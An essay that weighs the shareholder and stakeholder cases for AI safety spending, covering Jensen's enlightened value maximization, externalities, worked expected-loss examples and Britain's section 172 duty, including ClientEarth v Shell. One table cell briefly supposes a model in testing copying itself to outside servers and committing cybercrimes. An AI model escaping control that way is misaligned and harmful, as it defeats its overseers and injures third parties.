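# Enlightened shareholder value and the long-term business case for AI safety spending

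## What is the case that AI safety spending serves shareholders?

AI safety spending, in the broad sense, is all the money, computing power, staff time and delay that a company accepts to make harm from its AI less likely or less severe. Companies that build AI systems test models before release, pay researchers to study why models misbehave, look for criminals among their users and guard the models against theft. Managers can defend this spending on moral grounds, as a legal requirement, or as good business, because an accident would bring lawsuits, government restrictions and lost customers, and preventing it can cost less than paying for it.

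The business defence draws on a wider debate about whom companies are for. Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for the benefit of its shareholders. Under it, a director who wants to hold back a new model for two more months of testing has to explain what shareholders get in return for the lost sales. Enlightened shareholder value is a governance standard with the same beneficiary and a longer view: directors consider employees, customers and society as a way to serve shareholders in the long run. (The economist Michael Jensen built a related theory, enlightened value maximization, around the firm's total long-run market value.)

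Not every AI company accepts shareholder primacy. In a typical corporation, shareholders elect a board whose goal is to maximize value for them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic departed from that pattern because their founders doubted that the profit motive would be enough to control the risks of AI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that precedes a first public sale of shares, gives that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Such directors may approve safety spending that costs shareholders money. But a company that depends on investors'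 capital will find it easier to sustain spending that pays for itself, so the shareholder case matters there too.

### How an accident costs shareholders money

Suppose a company's AI coding agent introduces a bug into a widely used technology platform, and businesses that depend on the platform shut down for days. Some of them sue the developer. A regulator fines the developer, orders it to withdraw the model, or imposes testing rules that slow every later release. Unaffected customers read about the accident and buy from someone else. All three responses reduce the developer's future profits, and its share price is roughly what investors will pay for those profits. A developer that spends enough on testing to catch the bug avoids these losses.

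Anthropic has warned prospective investors that models might develop faster than adequate safety measures, raising the likelihood of "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

Trust can also bring in revenue that a less careful company would miss. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, credits the company's safety focus with helping it win over big business. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, compares publishing a model's flaws to a carmaker releasing crash-test studies. Footage of a dummy going through the windscreen is alarming, but a buyer who learns what the carmaker fixed afterwards may choose that car. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" Amodei says in *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*.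 She has a financial interest in making this argument, but the reasoning holds for any buyer who can tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

Much of the argument's appeal is that it requires little agreement. An investor who cares only about returns and thinks talk of human extinction is overblown can accept every step.

Caution reliably protects a company from government action only if officials want what the company wants. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to permit every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The company's limit on the use of its models thus brought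 on the kind of government action and threat to sales that caution is supposed to prevent.

### What counts as safety spending

Some safety work makes a better product, and a developer would pay for much of it even without the risk of being sued. Testing before release turns up faulty code and invented facts as well as dangerous behaviour. Alignment research, which tries to make models do what their developers and users intend, produces models that follow instructions more reliably. Security protects customers' data as well as the model itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw no conflict between making models "safe, secure, reliable, lower hallucinations" and having the best model, CIO Dive reported.

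Other safety work gives the buyer little or nothing. Monitoring accounts for signs of criminal use does not help an honest customer, who may well be annoyed when a filter blocks a legitimate question. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon protect people who will mostly never hear of the model. Staged release (a small group gets access first, everyone else later) and outright delay give buyers a better-tested model, but later, and the developer forgoes sales in the meantime. So the business case is easiest to make for spending that would probably happen anyway, and a company's total safety budget is a poor guide to how much it spends purely to protect other people.

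How far can ordinary profit-seeking carry the first kind of spending? Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, answers with a game-theoretic model of one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. Think of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency takes the blame; Tsoy assumes that the provider itself faces no liability and no direct damage to its reputation. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over the access fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and competes with the other agencies for customers. An agency's cost per unit of output is

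$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the effective amount of safety-training data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and *β* measures how quickly accidents become rarer as the data grow. More safety training lowers the agency's costs, so access to the model is worth more to it, and the provider collects part of that gain through the fee. Profit therefore pays for some safety even where no court would ever hold the provider responsible.

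The provider may still invest less than the amount that would maximize the industry's combined profit, because bargaining leaves part of the gain with the agencies. The agencies tend to invest more than that amount, because an agency with lower costs than its competitors takes business from them. Tsoy limits this analysis to lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophes.

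### Customers and third parties

The agencies in Tsoy's model can push for safety because they are paying for the product. Many of the people whom an AI system could hurt are not. Customer harm is harm to those who buy or use the product; third-party harm is harm to people who have no dealings with the company. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts accidents along this line and by size, with examples for AI:

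| | Customer harm | Third-party harm |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's faulty advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Large and rare | A coding agent's bug shuts down a core technology platform | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone stops it |

A customer who expects to get hurt will pay less or go elsewhere, and this gives the seller a reason to take care even without a court. The stranger whose computers the escaped model attacks has no purchase to withhold. Trout concludes from the economic literature that liability therefore matters more for third-party accidents, where market forces do much less to back it up. (Even for customers the market works imperfectly. The less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further sellers' care tends to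 fall short of the efficient level.)

Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction and not on the company. If a developer sells a subscription to a fraudster who uses the model to write convincing letters from a bank, the developer and the fraudster both gain, and the person who answers the letter bears the loss. Even a very long document for investors can pass over such costs. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote at that length about risks to shareholders but said little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus.

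Share prices show that investors distinguish sharply between harm to a firm's customers or investors and harm to third parties. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how British firms' shares moved when regulators announced penalties against them, starting from 341 enforcement cases between 2001 and 2011. British regulators made a single announcement at the end of each case, which included the penalty, and private lawsuits hardly ever followed. Any fall in market value beyond the fine and compensation was therefore a fair measure of lost reputation. That loss came to nearly nine times the fine when the firm had wronged its customers or investors, but the share price did not react when it had wronged third parties, such as the victims of money laundering.

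Polluters fare much the same. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, which leaves little room for a separate reputational loss. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with more recent data added and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

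None of these companies sold AI, and customers may react differently to an AI accident. A bank that launders money can still look after its depositors well, but when a model breaks into a stranger's computers, its buyers have reason to worry that it might do the same to theirs. Some would presumably leave. Still, the default expectation should be that the risk of losing customers' trust gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent harm to third parties, and that lawsuits and government action have to supply most of the incentive.

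### A worked example

A developer faces a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it $2 billion in damages, fines and lost business. A $100 million safety programme would cut the chance to 2%. The expected loss, meaning the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, is $200 million without the programme and $40 million with it. After paying for the programme, shareholders gain $60 million in expectation, so a board that cared only about the share price should approve it.

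The arithmetic is simple enough, and the conclusion depends on four assumptions, all of which can fail.

**The company pays the whole loss.** If half of the $2 billion falls on third parties who cannot recover it, because they cannot prove which model harmed them or because no law covers their case, the developer's expected saving drops to $80 million. The programme then loses shareholders $20 million, although it still leaves the world $60 million better off. Shareholders break even if the company expects to pay $1.25 billion of the loss, and the spending no longer serves them if it expects to pay less. Limited liability also caps shareholders' losses at what they invested, so a pension fund with $10 million in the developer's shares can lose that $10 million but owes the accident's victims nothing further, however large the damage.

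**It pays soon.** Investors value a dollar today above a dollar in five years, so they mark down future sums by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. At a discount rate of 10%, a $160 million saving that arrives in five years is worth about $99 million today, slightly less than the programme costs. A danger from next year's model can therefore justify the spending when the same danger from a model five years away cannot. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

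**It can estimate the odds.** The programme must lower the chance of the accident by at least five percentage points to break even. If that chance was only 4% to begin with, even eliminating it would save just $80 million, less than the programme costs. A developer that underestimates the danger, on the other hand, will reject programmes that would have saved it money. There is no long record of large AI accidents from which to estimate the odds, and Trout treats them as risks whose probability is very uncertain and will stay so for some time. For comparison, Nolan notes that Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A similarly wide range for the accident would be larger than the five-point reduction on which the decision depends.

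**It loses no ground to rivals.** The shareholders' $60 million gain is also the most that the developer can afford to lose to competitors. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a month above its running costs, and a delay for testing forfeits those sales, a delay of about two days would wipe out the gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that a company that postpones a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has acknowledged that it is difficult to balance safety against commercial pressure.

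Rivals also affect the return on safety spending. Safety research costs a lot up front, and competitors can often use the results, so the company that pays for it keeps only part of the benefit. A developer's own care also cannot protect it from the effects of someone else's accident. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident with any company's frontier AI could set off a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. Competition does sometimes encourage safety, as it does among Tsoy's travel agencies, where being safer wins customers, but only when customers bear the harm themselves or care enough about it to change supplier.

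## What does enlightened value maximization say?

In the shareholder case, safety spending is an investment that has to earn back its cost. Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, applied the same test more broadly. He argued that a firm should have a single objective, to maximize its total long-run market value, and should treat employees, customers and communities well to the extent that doing so raises that value.

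Some commentators thought Jensen had changed his mind, and one compared the change to a religious conversion. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, disagrees. Companies have always needed motivated workers and satisfied customers to be valuable, so in Stulz's view the word "enlightened" adds nothing. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita make a similar complaint about enlightened shareholder value, which Britain has written into its company law. Jensen's real disagreement was with people who want managers to serve several groups at once, and his first objection to them was logical.

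### Why only one objective?

Suppose a developer can test a new model for as many weeks as it likes before release. The first week or two may help both sales and safety. After that, each further week makes an accident less likely and costs the company sales. No number of weeks gives both the highest profit and the lowest risk, so a manager with instructions to maximize both has no way to choose. The manager first has to decide how much profit a given reduction in risk is worth:

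$$\text{score} = \text{profit} - \lambda \times \text{probability of an accident}$$

Here *λ* is the cost in dollars that the manager assigns to an accident. With *λ* fixed, the score is the only thing left to maximize.

Jensen's logic is right, but it shows only that a manager needs some *λ*, which could be any number. A firm that maximizes its own value sets *λ* at what an accident would cost the firm. A more public-spirited firm could set it at what an accident would cost everyone and still have a single objective. In *The stakeholder corporation and social welfare*, Fleurbaey and Ponthière (2023) describe a firm of roughly this kind, which maximizes the combined gains of its customers and suppliers, including workers. They admit that those gains are hard to measure, but find that managers can pursue them with simple rules, by maximizing profit within constraints. They also find that ordinary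 firms, which maximize profit without those constraints, have a competitive edge. A firm with the better objective could therefore lose the market to ordinary firms.

Jensen's practical worry was that managers would never name a *λ*. Advocates of stakeholder theory want managers to consider everyone with a stake in the firm, but he complained that these advocates refuse to specify how to trade one group's interests against another's. A chief executive could justify cutting testing from eight weeks to two by pointing to the customers waiting for the model, or extending it to sixteen by pointing to the public. Neither decision fails any stated standard, so the board has no basis for dismissing the chief executive in either case. Jensen suspected that this was part of the theory's appeal to managers.

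Jensen had the same objection to the Balanced Scorecard, a management tool that can rate a business on two dozen measures without fixing how much each one counts. In the 2002 version of the article, he calls it "a scorecard that gives no score". If a frontier developer tracked faults found, accounts banned, customer complaints and weeks of delay this way, it could not tell whether it was doing better overall when two of the measures moved in opposite directions. Jensen thought such lists could help managers understand where value comes from, but he opposed using them to judge or pay people.

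### A dollar of value for a dollar of spending

Jensen's decision rule is that managers should spend a further dollar on any group only if it adds at least a dollar to the firm's long-run value. If *V*(*s*) is that value before subtracting a safety budget of *s*, the budget should grow for as long as

$$\frac{dV}{ds} \geq 1$$

The developer in the earlier example faces a 10% chance of a $2 billion accident and can reduce that chance to 2% for $100 million. Suppose the programme has three parts, and the safety team would start with the most useful one.

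| Part of the programme | Cost | Chance of an accident | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for common faults | $40 million | falls from 10% to 5% | $100 million |
| Outside experts try to defeat the safeguards | $30 million | falls from 5% to 3% | $40 million |
| A long search for rare faults | $30 million | falls from 3% to 2% | $20 million |

The whole programme costs $100 million and avoids $160 million of expected loss, but the rule applies to each further dollar, and the third part costs $30 million to avoid $20 million. Under the rule, the board should fund the first two parts and refuse the third. This raises the firm's gain from $60 million to $70 million and leaves the chance of an accident at 3% instead of reducing it to 2%. A safety team that defends its budget by its average return therefore risks losing the last part.

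The cost of computing power is what customers would have paid for it. If the team wants a month on machines that would otherwise bring in $15 million, its tests have to prevent at least $15 million in expected losses, even if the machines cost only $5 million to run.

Jensen did not expect every team to do these calculations. He thought divisions and lower levels should generally be scored on something other than firm value. A safety team, for example, might be scored on the number of serious faults it catches before release. He also did not think the rule would inspire anyone. Value maximization, he wrote, is "not a vision or a strategy or even a purpose". It is how the organization keeps score, and top managers have to supply the vision. So a frontier developer can sincerely recruit researchers to protect humanity while its board sets their budget by the dollar rule. The researchers may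 well object when the board refuses to search for rare faults. If enough of them would resign over it, the cost of losing them counts in favour of the search.

### What counts as value

Jensen defined value as the worth of all the financial claims on a firm, including debt as well as shares. This definition matters for safety because shareholders can profit from a gamble that reduces the firm's total value.

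A hypothetical developer owes its lenders $1 billion. If it finishes testing its new model, the business will be worth $1.5 billion. If it releases the model at once, the business is equally likely to be worth $2.3 billion or, after an accident, $300 million.

| Expected value of the claims | Finish testing | Release at once |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | $500 million | $650 million |
| Debt | $1,000 million | $650 million |
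| Total | $1,500 million | $1,300 million |

Shareholders prefer the immediate release because the lenders absorb most of the loss if it goes wrong. As Stulz recounts, Jensen's early work already examined this incentive to take risks at the lenders' expense. Under Jensen's standard, the board should finish testing because immediate release destroys $200 million of total value. Here his theory favors safety more than a strict concern for shareholders would. But it does nothing directly for people injured in an accident, who hold no financial claim on the firm. The table includes their losses only if the firm has to compensate them.

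Treating everyone except investors as a cost also assumes that the firm knows what it owes them. Licht points out in *The Maximands of Corporate Governance* that the standard economic argument for a single objective implicitly assumes all other claims on the company are fixed and well defined, when in practice people can dispute them in good faith. If a fraudster uses a model to cheat someone, the developer might owe the victim full compensation or nothing, and the value of preventing the fraud depends on which. Licht concludes that managers have to reconcile several interests at once, but he still endorses shareholder wealth as the second-best goal for American managers.

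Long-run value can also differ from today's share price. Jensen accepted that investors are often ignorant of what managers are doing, and that markets may not understand a policy until its results appear in the firm's cash flows. He thought directors who know something the market does not should resist its pressure, while explaining themselves as well as they can. For example, a developer's testers might discover a way to make a new model help with cyberattacks, and publishing the details would help criminals. If the directors postpone the release without giving the full reason and the shares fall, they may still have done the right thing by Jensen's standard.

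They may also have been wrong, or have had other motives. Stulz remarks that a younger Jensen might have suspected that managers who claim to know better than the market are protecting their own positions. When a decision appears to reduce the firm's value, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the managers have good information they cannot share or simply like the policy. Stulz considers this one of the hardest problems in judging managers.

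### Can anyone measure long-run value?

Jensen wanted a score that investors could use to hold managers to account, but nobody can calculate the one he chose at the time of the decision. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, argues that profit maximization is hard to monitor, contrary to what some of its defenders claim. American courts defer to managers' business judgement because judges cannot work out what will maximize profits.

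He illustrates this with a 1968 case about Wrigley Field, the home of the Chicago Cubs baseball team. Every other team had installed lights so that it could play at night and sell more tickets. The Cubs' directors refused, and were sued for breaching their duties. According to the complaint, the controlling shareholder, Mr. Wrigley, had admitted that he was not interested in whether lights would benefit the club financially. He thought that baseball was a "daytime sport" and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit because a worse neighbourhood might reduce attendance or the value of the property in the long run. It did not ask whether Wrigley had acted for that reason, or whether such losses were at all likely.

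Elhauge finds it hard to think of any socially responsible conduct that managers could not defend as a way to avoid trouble with consumers, employees or regulators. The business case for AI safety is very similar. Donohue, in *Comment on Elhauge*, likewise observes that a well-advised manager can protect virtually any decision from legal attack by using the right words. A manager who spends too little on safety can use them just as easily. A chief executive could close the safety team and say that the company's long-run future depends on reaching the market first.

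Jensen's defenders have a partial answer. Long-run value is at least a fact about the world, and it becomes clearer as cash flows come in, whereas no future event could show whether a manager had struck the right balance among interests that nobody had weighted. This answer works well for everyday faults, because a company can see after a year or two whether better testing has reduced complaints and refunds.

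A company's financial results are a poor measure of how well its managers handle the risk of rare disasters. A developer that runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each year has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a developer that runs a 5% risk has a 60% chance. After ten years without a catastrophe, a board would still have little idea which of the two it had overseen, and the managers who took five times the risk would probably have reported higher profits.

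Occasionally a takeover bid puts a price on the disagreement. Elhauge imagines a timber company that refrains from clear-cutting its land, which managers could defend as good for business in the long run, until a firm known for clear-cutting offers far more than the current share price. If a buyer offered a 30% premium for a frontier developer and planned to abolish most of its safety work, the directors would find it much harder to maintain that the work paid for itself. (The buyer might be mistaken about the risk, of course, or might expect other people to bear it.)

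### The case for stakeholder theory

R. Edward Freeman, whose 1984 book *Strategic Management* is a founding text of stakeholder theory, does not accept that a single objective makes a manager's job easier. In *Stakeholder Theory and "The Corporate Objective Revisited"* (2004), Freeman, Wicks and Parmar replied to Anant Sundaram and Andrew Inkpen, whose position is close to Jensen's. Freeman, Wicks and Parmar argue that managers must take into account the legitimate interests of those "who can affect (or be affected by)" the firm's activities. In their view, managers should ask what the firm is for and what responsibilities they have to these groups, and profit results from doing this well.

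Much of this is compatible with Jensen, who held that a firm cannot maximize its value while mistreating "any important constituency". Freeman and his colleagues see no need to set the two theories against each other, since a firm creates value for shareholders by making things that customers want and offering jobs that people are willing to take. They object to the single-objective view because of what it does to managers' judgement. They argue that the world is too complicated for anyone to trace each decision through to the share price, and that a person who wants to maximize something may do better by not consciously aiming at it. This seems true of safety work. An engineer can say whether a model still has a dangerous fault, but can only guess whether two more weeks of testing would add $3 million to the firm's long-run value.

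They also deny that maximizing shareholder value is a neutral, scientific standard. Suppose that the same fault in a model costs two people $10,000 each. One runs a business that will cancel a $1 million contract if the fault recurs. The other is a stranger who will never learn that the model was involved. Jensen's rule justifies a large effort to protect the first person and nothing for the second, although their injuries are identical. This is a moral position and needs a moral defence. One possible defence is that protecting strangers is the government's job. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales object that market value is the wrong target even for serving shareholders if they would give up some money to prevent harm.

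Freeman and colleagues also argue that shareholder value leads to "moral myopia", because managers who believe their only duty is to make money for shareholders will find it easier to excuse harm to everyone else. They cite the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth, but these are weak examples. Freeman and colleagues concede that believers in shareholder value deplore what those managers did, and the frauds were ruinous for shareholders, so Jensen could condemn them by his own standard. A better example would be a company that harmed strangers, kept the profits and suffered no consequences.

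Stakeholder theory does not handle that company very well either. The stranger counts as a stakeholder because the firm's activities affect her. But Freeman and his colleagues say managers must resolve conflicts because unhappy stakeholders will otherwise leave the deal or turn to politics, and the stranger has no deal to leave. They also do not supply a *λ*, so a manager who accepts that she matters still does not know whether to test for two weeks or sixteen. Their reply therefore does not resolve Jensen's complaint about tradeoffs, though their complaint about what his own tradeoff leaves out still stands.

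### The condition about externalities and monopoly

Jensen claimed that two centuries of economics and finance imply that social welfare is greatest when every firm maximizes its total market value, but he qualified the claim with "in the absence of externalities and monopoly".

The reasoning behind it is simple. Workers will not take a job that pays less than their time is worth to them, and suppliers will not sell for less than they could get elsewhere. Customers will not pay more than a product is worth to them. If a firm's revenue still exceeds its costs, it has turned resources into something that people value more highly, and its profit is part of society's gain. An externality breaks the connection. Leaving aside what customers and suppliers gain from trading with the firm, its contribution to society is

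$$W = V - H$$

where *V* is the value of the firm and *H* is the harm that other people suffer without compensation. A decision that raises *V* by $10 million and *H* by $50 million makes society $40 million poorer, and a value-maximizing board should approve it.

Under enlightened value maximization, the size of the harm to third parties makes no difference to the board's decision if the firm pays for none of it. The search for rare faults costs $30 million and saves the firm an expected $20 million by removing one percentage point of risk. If outsiders would also lose $2 billion, which the firm will never have to pay, the search avoids $40 million of expected loss in total. Society would want the search, but the board would still reject it. The board would also reject it if outsiders stood to lose $200 billion, even though the search would then save them an expected $2 billion.

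Shareholders may neglect even people who deal with the firm. In *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation*, Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2015) model a large firm whose decisions affect how much risk its workers and consumers face. Shareholders do not bear the harm to those groups, so the firm invests too little in prevention, even in a competitive market. The paper proposes creating new property rights and having managers maximize the firm's total value. For instance, customers and workers could hold claims that lost value whenever the firm became more dangerous. If managers had to include those claims in the total, following Jensen's rule would lead them to invest more in prevention. This solution is elegant because it keeps the rule and only adds to the claims that managers count. It is much harder to imagine for frontier AI, where everyone a model could hurt might have to hold a claim.

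The monopoly condition matters too, since only a few companies build frontier models. Suppose a developer could release a model six weeks early and take $500 million of profit from a rival that would have served the same customers just as well. Under Jensen's rule, the developer should count that $500 million as a cost of six weeks of extra testing. Society would lose almost nothing from the delay, because the rival would earn the profit instead. Where a few firms compete for large profits, Jensen's rule can therefore overstate the cost of delay as well as leave out part of the benefit.

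He left both problems to government. Lawmakers should make firms bear the costs they cause, and managers should then maximize value within those rules. This can work without changing managers' motives. If a court would make the developer pay the outsiders' $2 billion, for example, the search for rare faults saves the firm $40 million and passes the test. But under this theory, a firm has no reason to spend on preventing harm to third parties unless the law or its trading partners give it one. Anyone who cites Jensen to show that a frontier developer serves society best by maximizing its value has to assume that governments have already dealt with the externalities.

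Elhauge doubts that they ever could. A law broad enough to catch all harmful conduct would also catch a lot of harmless conduct, so lawmakers leave gaps, which societies have always relied on conscience and social disapproval to fill. The scattered shareholders of a large company feel little of that pressure and often know nothing of the conduct, but its managers do feel it, and Elhauge wants them to be free to act on it at some cost to profits. He acknowledges that his argument depends on social norms encouraging the right conduct. AI is so new that people may not yet have agreed on what counts as disgraceful.

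The theory also has an internal problem, because the dollar rule applies to lobbying as it does to any other expense. A $10 million campaign that relieves the developer of $50 million in expected liability earns five dollars for each dollar spent, twice the return on the best part of the safety programme. The campaign prevents no accidents and moves the loss onto other people. Unless something else restrains them, managers who follow the rule have a reason to weaken the laws that are supposed to make the rule serve society.

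Fleurbaey and Ponthière propose that a responsible firm do part of the government's work itself. When deciding whether to enter a market for the long term, the firm should first subtract from its expected profit a charge equal to the harm it would cause outsiders (economists call this Pigouvian pricing, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxes of this kind). A developer that followed this advice would make the subtraction before deciding whether to build a more dangerous kind of model at all, though its rivals would not have to do the same.

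## Does a legal duty to consider the long term change what directors spend?

Jensen's dollar rule is only advice, but Britain has made a closely related idea, enlightened shareholder value, a legal duty. Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to do what they honestly believe will "promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members", who in an ordinary company are its shareholders. When deciding what to do, directors must consider the likely long-term consequences, employees' interests, relationships with suppliers and customers, the effect on the community and the environment, the company's reputation for high standards, and fairness between shareholders.

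Suppose the board of a British AI developer is choosing between releasing a model now and testing it for eight more weeks. The directors have to consider the people the model could hurt, because the community is among the interests the law requires them to consider. If they then conclude in good faith that an immediate release would be better for shareholders, they have met their legal duty.

The experts who designed the rule did not intend to change whom companies serve. According to *The Impact of Enlightened Shareholder Value* (Keay and Iqbal, 2019), they thought that people misunderstood the existing law and that some directors managed only for the short term. Before the rule took effect in 2007, one lawyer predicted it would be a "damp squib", while others expected "radical change".

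The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* say that directors must do more than pay "lip service" to the listed factors. But the notes also say that a director acting in good faith is not liable for a lapse in process that made no difference to the decision. A director who acted in good faith but forgot about the community would therefore not be liable if considering it would have led to the same choice.

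Directors owe this duty to the company, so employees, neighbours and customers cannot sue them for breaching it. The company can sue, but its board would have to decide to do so, and boards seldom sue their own members. Shareholders can also sue on the company's behalf, through a derivative claim, if a court gives permission. Any compensation goes to the company.

### ClientEarth v Shell

In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, tried to bring such a claim against eleven of the company's directors. It argued that demand for oil would fall and governments would restrict oil use, so a board that prepared badly was putting shareholders' money at risk. Shell had promised to reach net zero emissions by 2050, but it had no earlier target for the absolute emissions from customers' use of its products, and it was still developing new oil and gas fields. ClientEarth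 also accused the directors of failing to comply with a Dutch court's order to cut Shell's net emissions by 45% by 2030.

In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, the judge accepted for the purposes of the application that Shell faced material and foreseeable climate risks, and Shell broadly agreed (Trower, 2023). But he refused to let the claim continue, mainly because weighing one risk against another is the directors' job. ClientEarth had asked him to recognize more specific duties, including one to give climate risk "appropriate weight", but under the Act the directors decide how much weight each factor deserves. The test under section 172 is what they actually believed, so directors who honestly believe a policy is good for the company do not breach their duty, even if that belief is unreasonable and mistaken.

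Directors also owe a duty of reasonable care, which holds them to an objective standard. To rely on that duty, ClientEarth had to show that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's approach. Its main evidence came from one of its own lawyers, who disclaimed any expertise in climate science or oil prices. He also wrote only about climate risk, so he could not explain how the directors had misjudged the balance between that risk and everything else that affects Shell.

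Trower also doubted ClientEarth's motives. Because it held only 27 shares, he inferred that its real interest was in promoting its own climate policy and not in Shell's success. Other shareholders had backed the directors' strategy with 88.4% of votes in 2021 and 80% in 2022, while those who supported the lawsuit held about 0.17% of the shares. The Court of Appeal declined to hear the case. ClientEarth's *Court fails to engage with key climate risk arguments* (2023) says that the High Court never considered the merits. There was no trial, but Trower did examine the evidence and found it too weak to justify one.

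A similar lawsuit over AI would face the same obstacles. The claimant would need experts to testify that no reasonable board would have released the model, but experts disagree widely about how dangerous models are and how to test them. If the claimant were a charity that bought a few shares to protect the public, the court would also have reason to suspect that it was suing for the public's sake and not the company's. A court is therefore most likely to turn away the people who most want to use section 172 to protect outsiders.

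A better-prepared claimant might do better, especially against directors who had never discussed a serious risk, whereas Shell's directors had a published plan. The duty gives a board good reason to adopt a safety policy and keep a record of discussing it, but much less reason to fund the policy well.

### What changed after 2007

The evidence about conduct comes from what companies publish and what directors report about themselves, not from company budgets. Keay and Iqbal read the reports of the eight retailers in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, for five years between 2006 and 2015. They compared the companies' stated aims, references to the new duty, and accounts of how they treated employees, suppliers and the environment.

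Very little had changed. All eight companies already discussed these groups in 2006, before the duty took effect. Three later mentioned section 172, but none explained how its directors weighed one group's interests against another's. The clearest change in aims was at Kingfisher, the home-improvement retailer, which moved from a balanced set of goals in 2006 to an emphasis on shareholder returns by 2010, probably because it had been through some difficult years.

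A shop that mistreats its customers or staff soon loses them, so retailers already had commercial reasons to do much of what the section requires. That left less for the section to change. An industry whose accidents mostly hurt strangers would be a more informative test.

A government-commissioned evaluation in 2010, which Keay and Iqbal also discuss, surveyed directors more widely. Only 17% said that section 172 had changed their behaviour, and 62% of companies disagreed that it had affected how directors carried out their duties. Some of those directors may already have been doing what the law required. Others had barely noticed the change. When the researchers asked which changes to directors' duties they knew of, without naming any, 11% mentioned section 172.

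Britain has since required larger companies to publish a statement on how their directors considered the listed factors. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees corporate reporting, says some companies told it that the requirement had made boards and managers think more deeply about the people their business affects. That effect is real but modest. More thought may sometimes lead to more spending, but it isn't evidence that any company spent more on preventing harm.

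### Why the wording may not matter

Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita argue in *Does Enlightened Shareholder Value Add Value?* (2022) that nobody should have expected a much larger effect. Ordinary shareholder value already requires directors to treat other people well when doing so benefits shareholders. Even Milton Friedman, the economist best known for arguing that business should pursue profit, accepted that a company might spend money on its local community to attract good workers. The enlightened version requires the same spending and also stops where shareholders would begin to lose.

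In the earlier safety programme example, a board that maximizes shareholder value refuses to spend $30 million searching for rare faults because the search would save the company only an expected $20 million. If a new law requires the board to consider the community as a means to shareholder value, the board still refuses, because the $20 million already includes whatever an angry community could cost the company.

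Supporters of enlightened shareholder value often reply that the interests of shareholders and other stakeholders converge in the long term. The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, called the interests of all stakeholders "inseparable in the long term". Bebchuk and colleagues call this the "win-win illusion" and give a hypothetical example of a conflict that would persist in the long term. An oil company expects huge profits from a project, even after allowing for damage to its reputation, but the project would emit more carbon than is good for society.

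They concede that the wording could matter in principle. The two standards lead to the same decisions only if directors take full account of the long term and know the consequences of their choices, courts defer to directors, and outsiders judge a company by its conduct rather than its language. Each of these conditions can fail, and each failure suggests a possible defence of the enlightened standard.

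Directors may be short-sighted, for example, but a chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's revenue presumably already knows that accidents are bad for business in the long run. Bebchuk and colleagues doubt that a reminder would outweigh the bonus, and they would prefer to change how companies pay executives. Ho (2010), in *Enlightened Shareholder Value*, had earlier offered a more hopeful account, in which large investors persuade directors. Pension funds and similar institutions were starting to treat a company's effects on workers, communities and the environment as financial risks, both to the company and to their whole portfolios. If the people who elect directors care about such risks, directors have an incentive to care too. This is a good answer to short-sightedness, although it relies on investors and not on the wording of a statute. The largest asset managers have also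 been careful to say that they care about groups other than shareholders because of the effect on returns.

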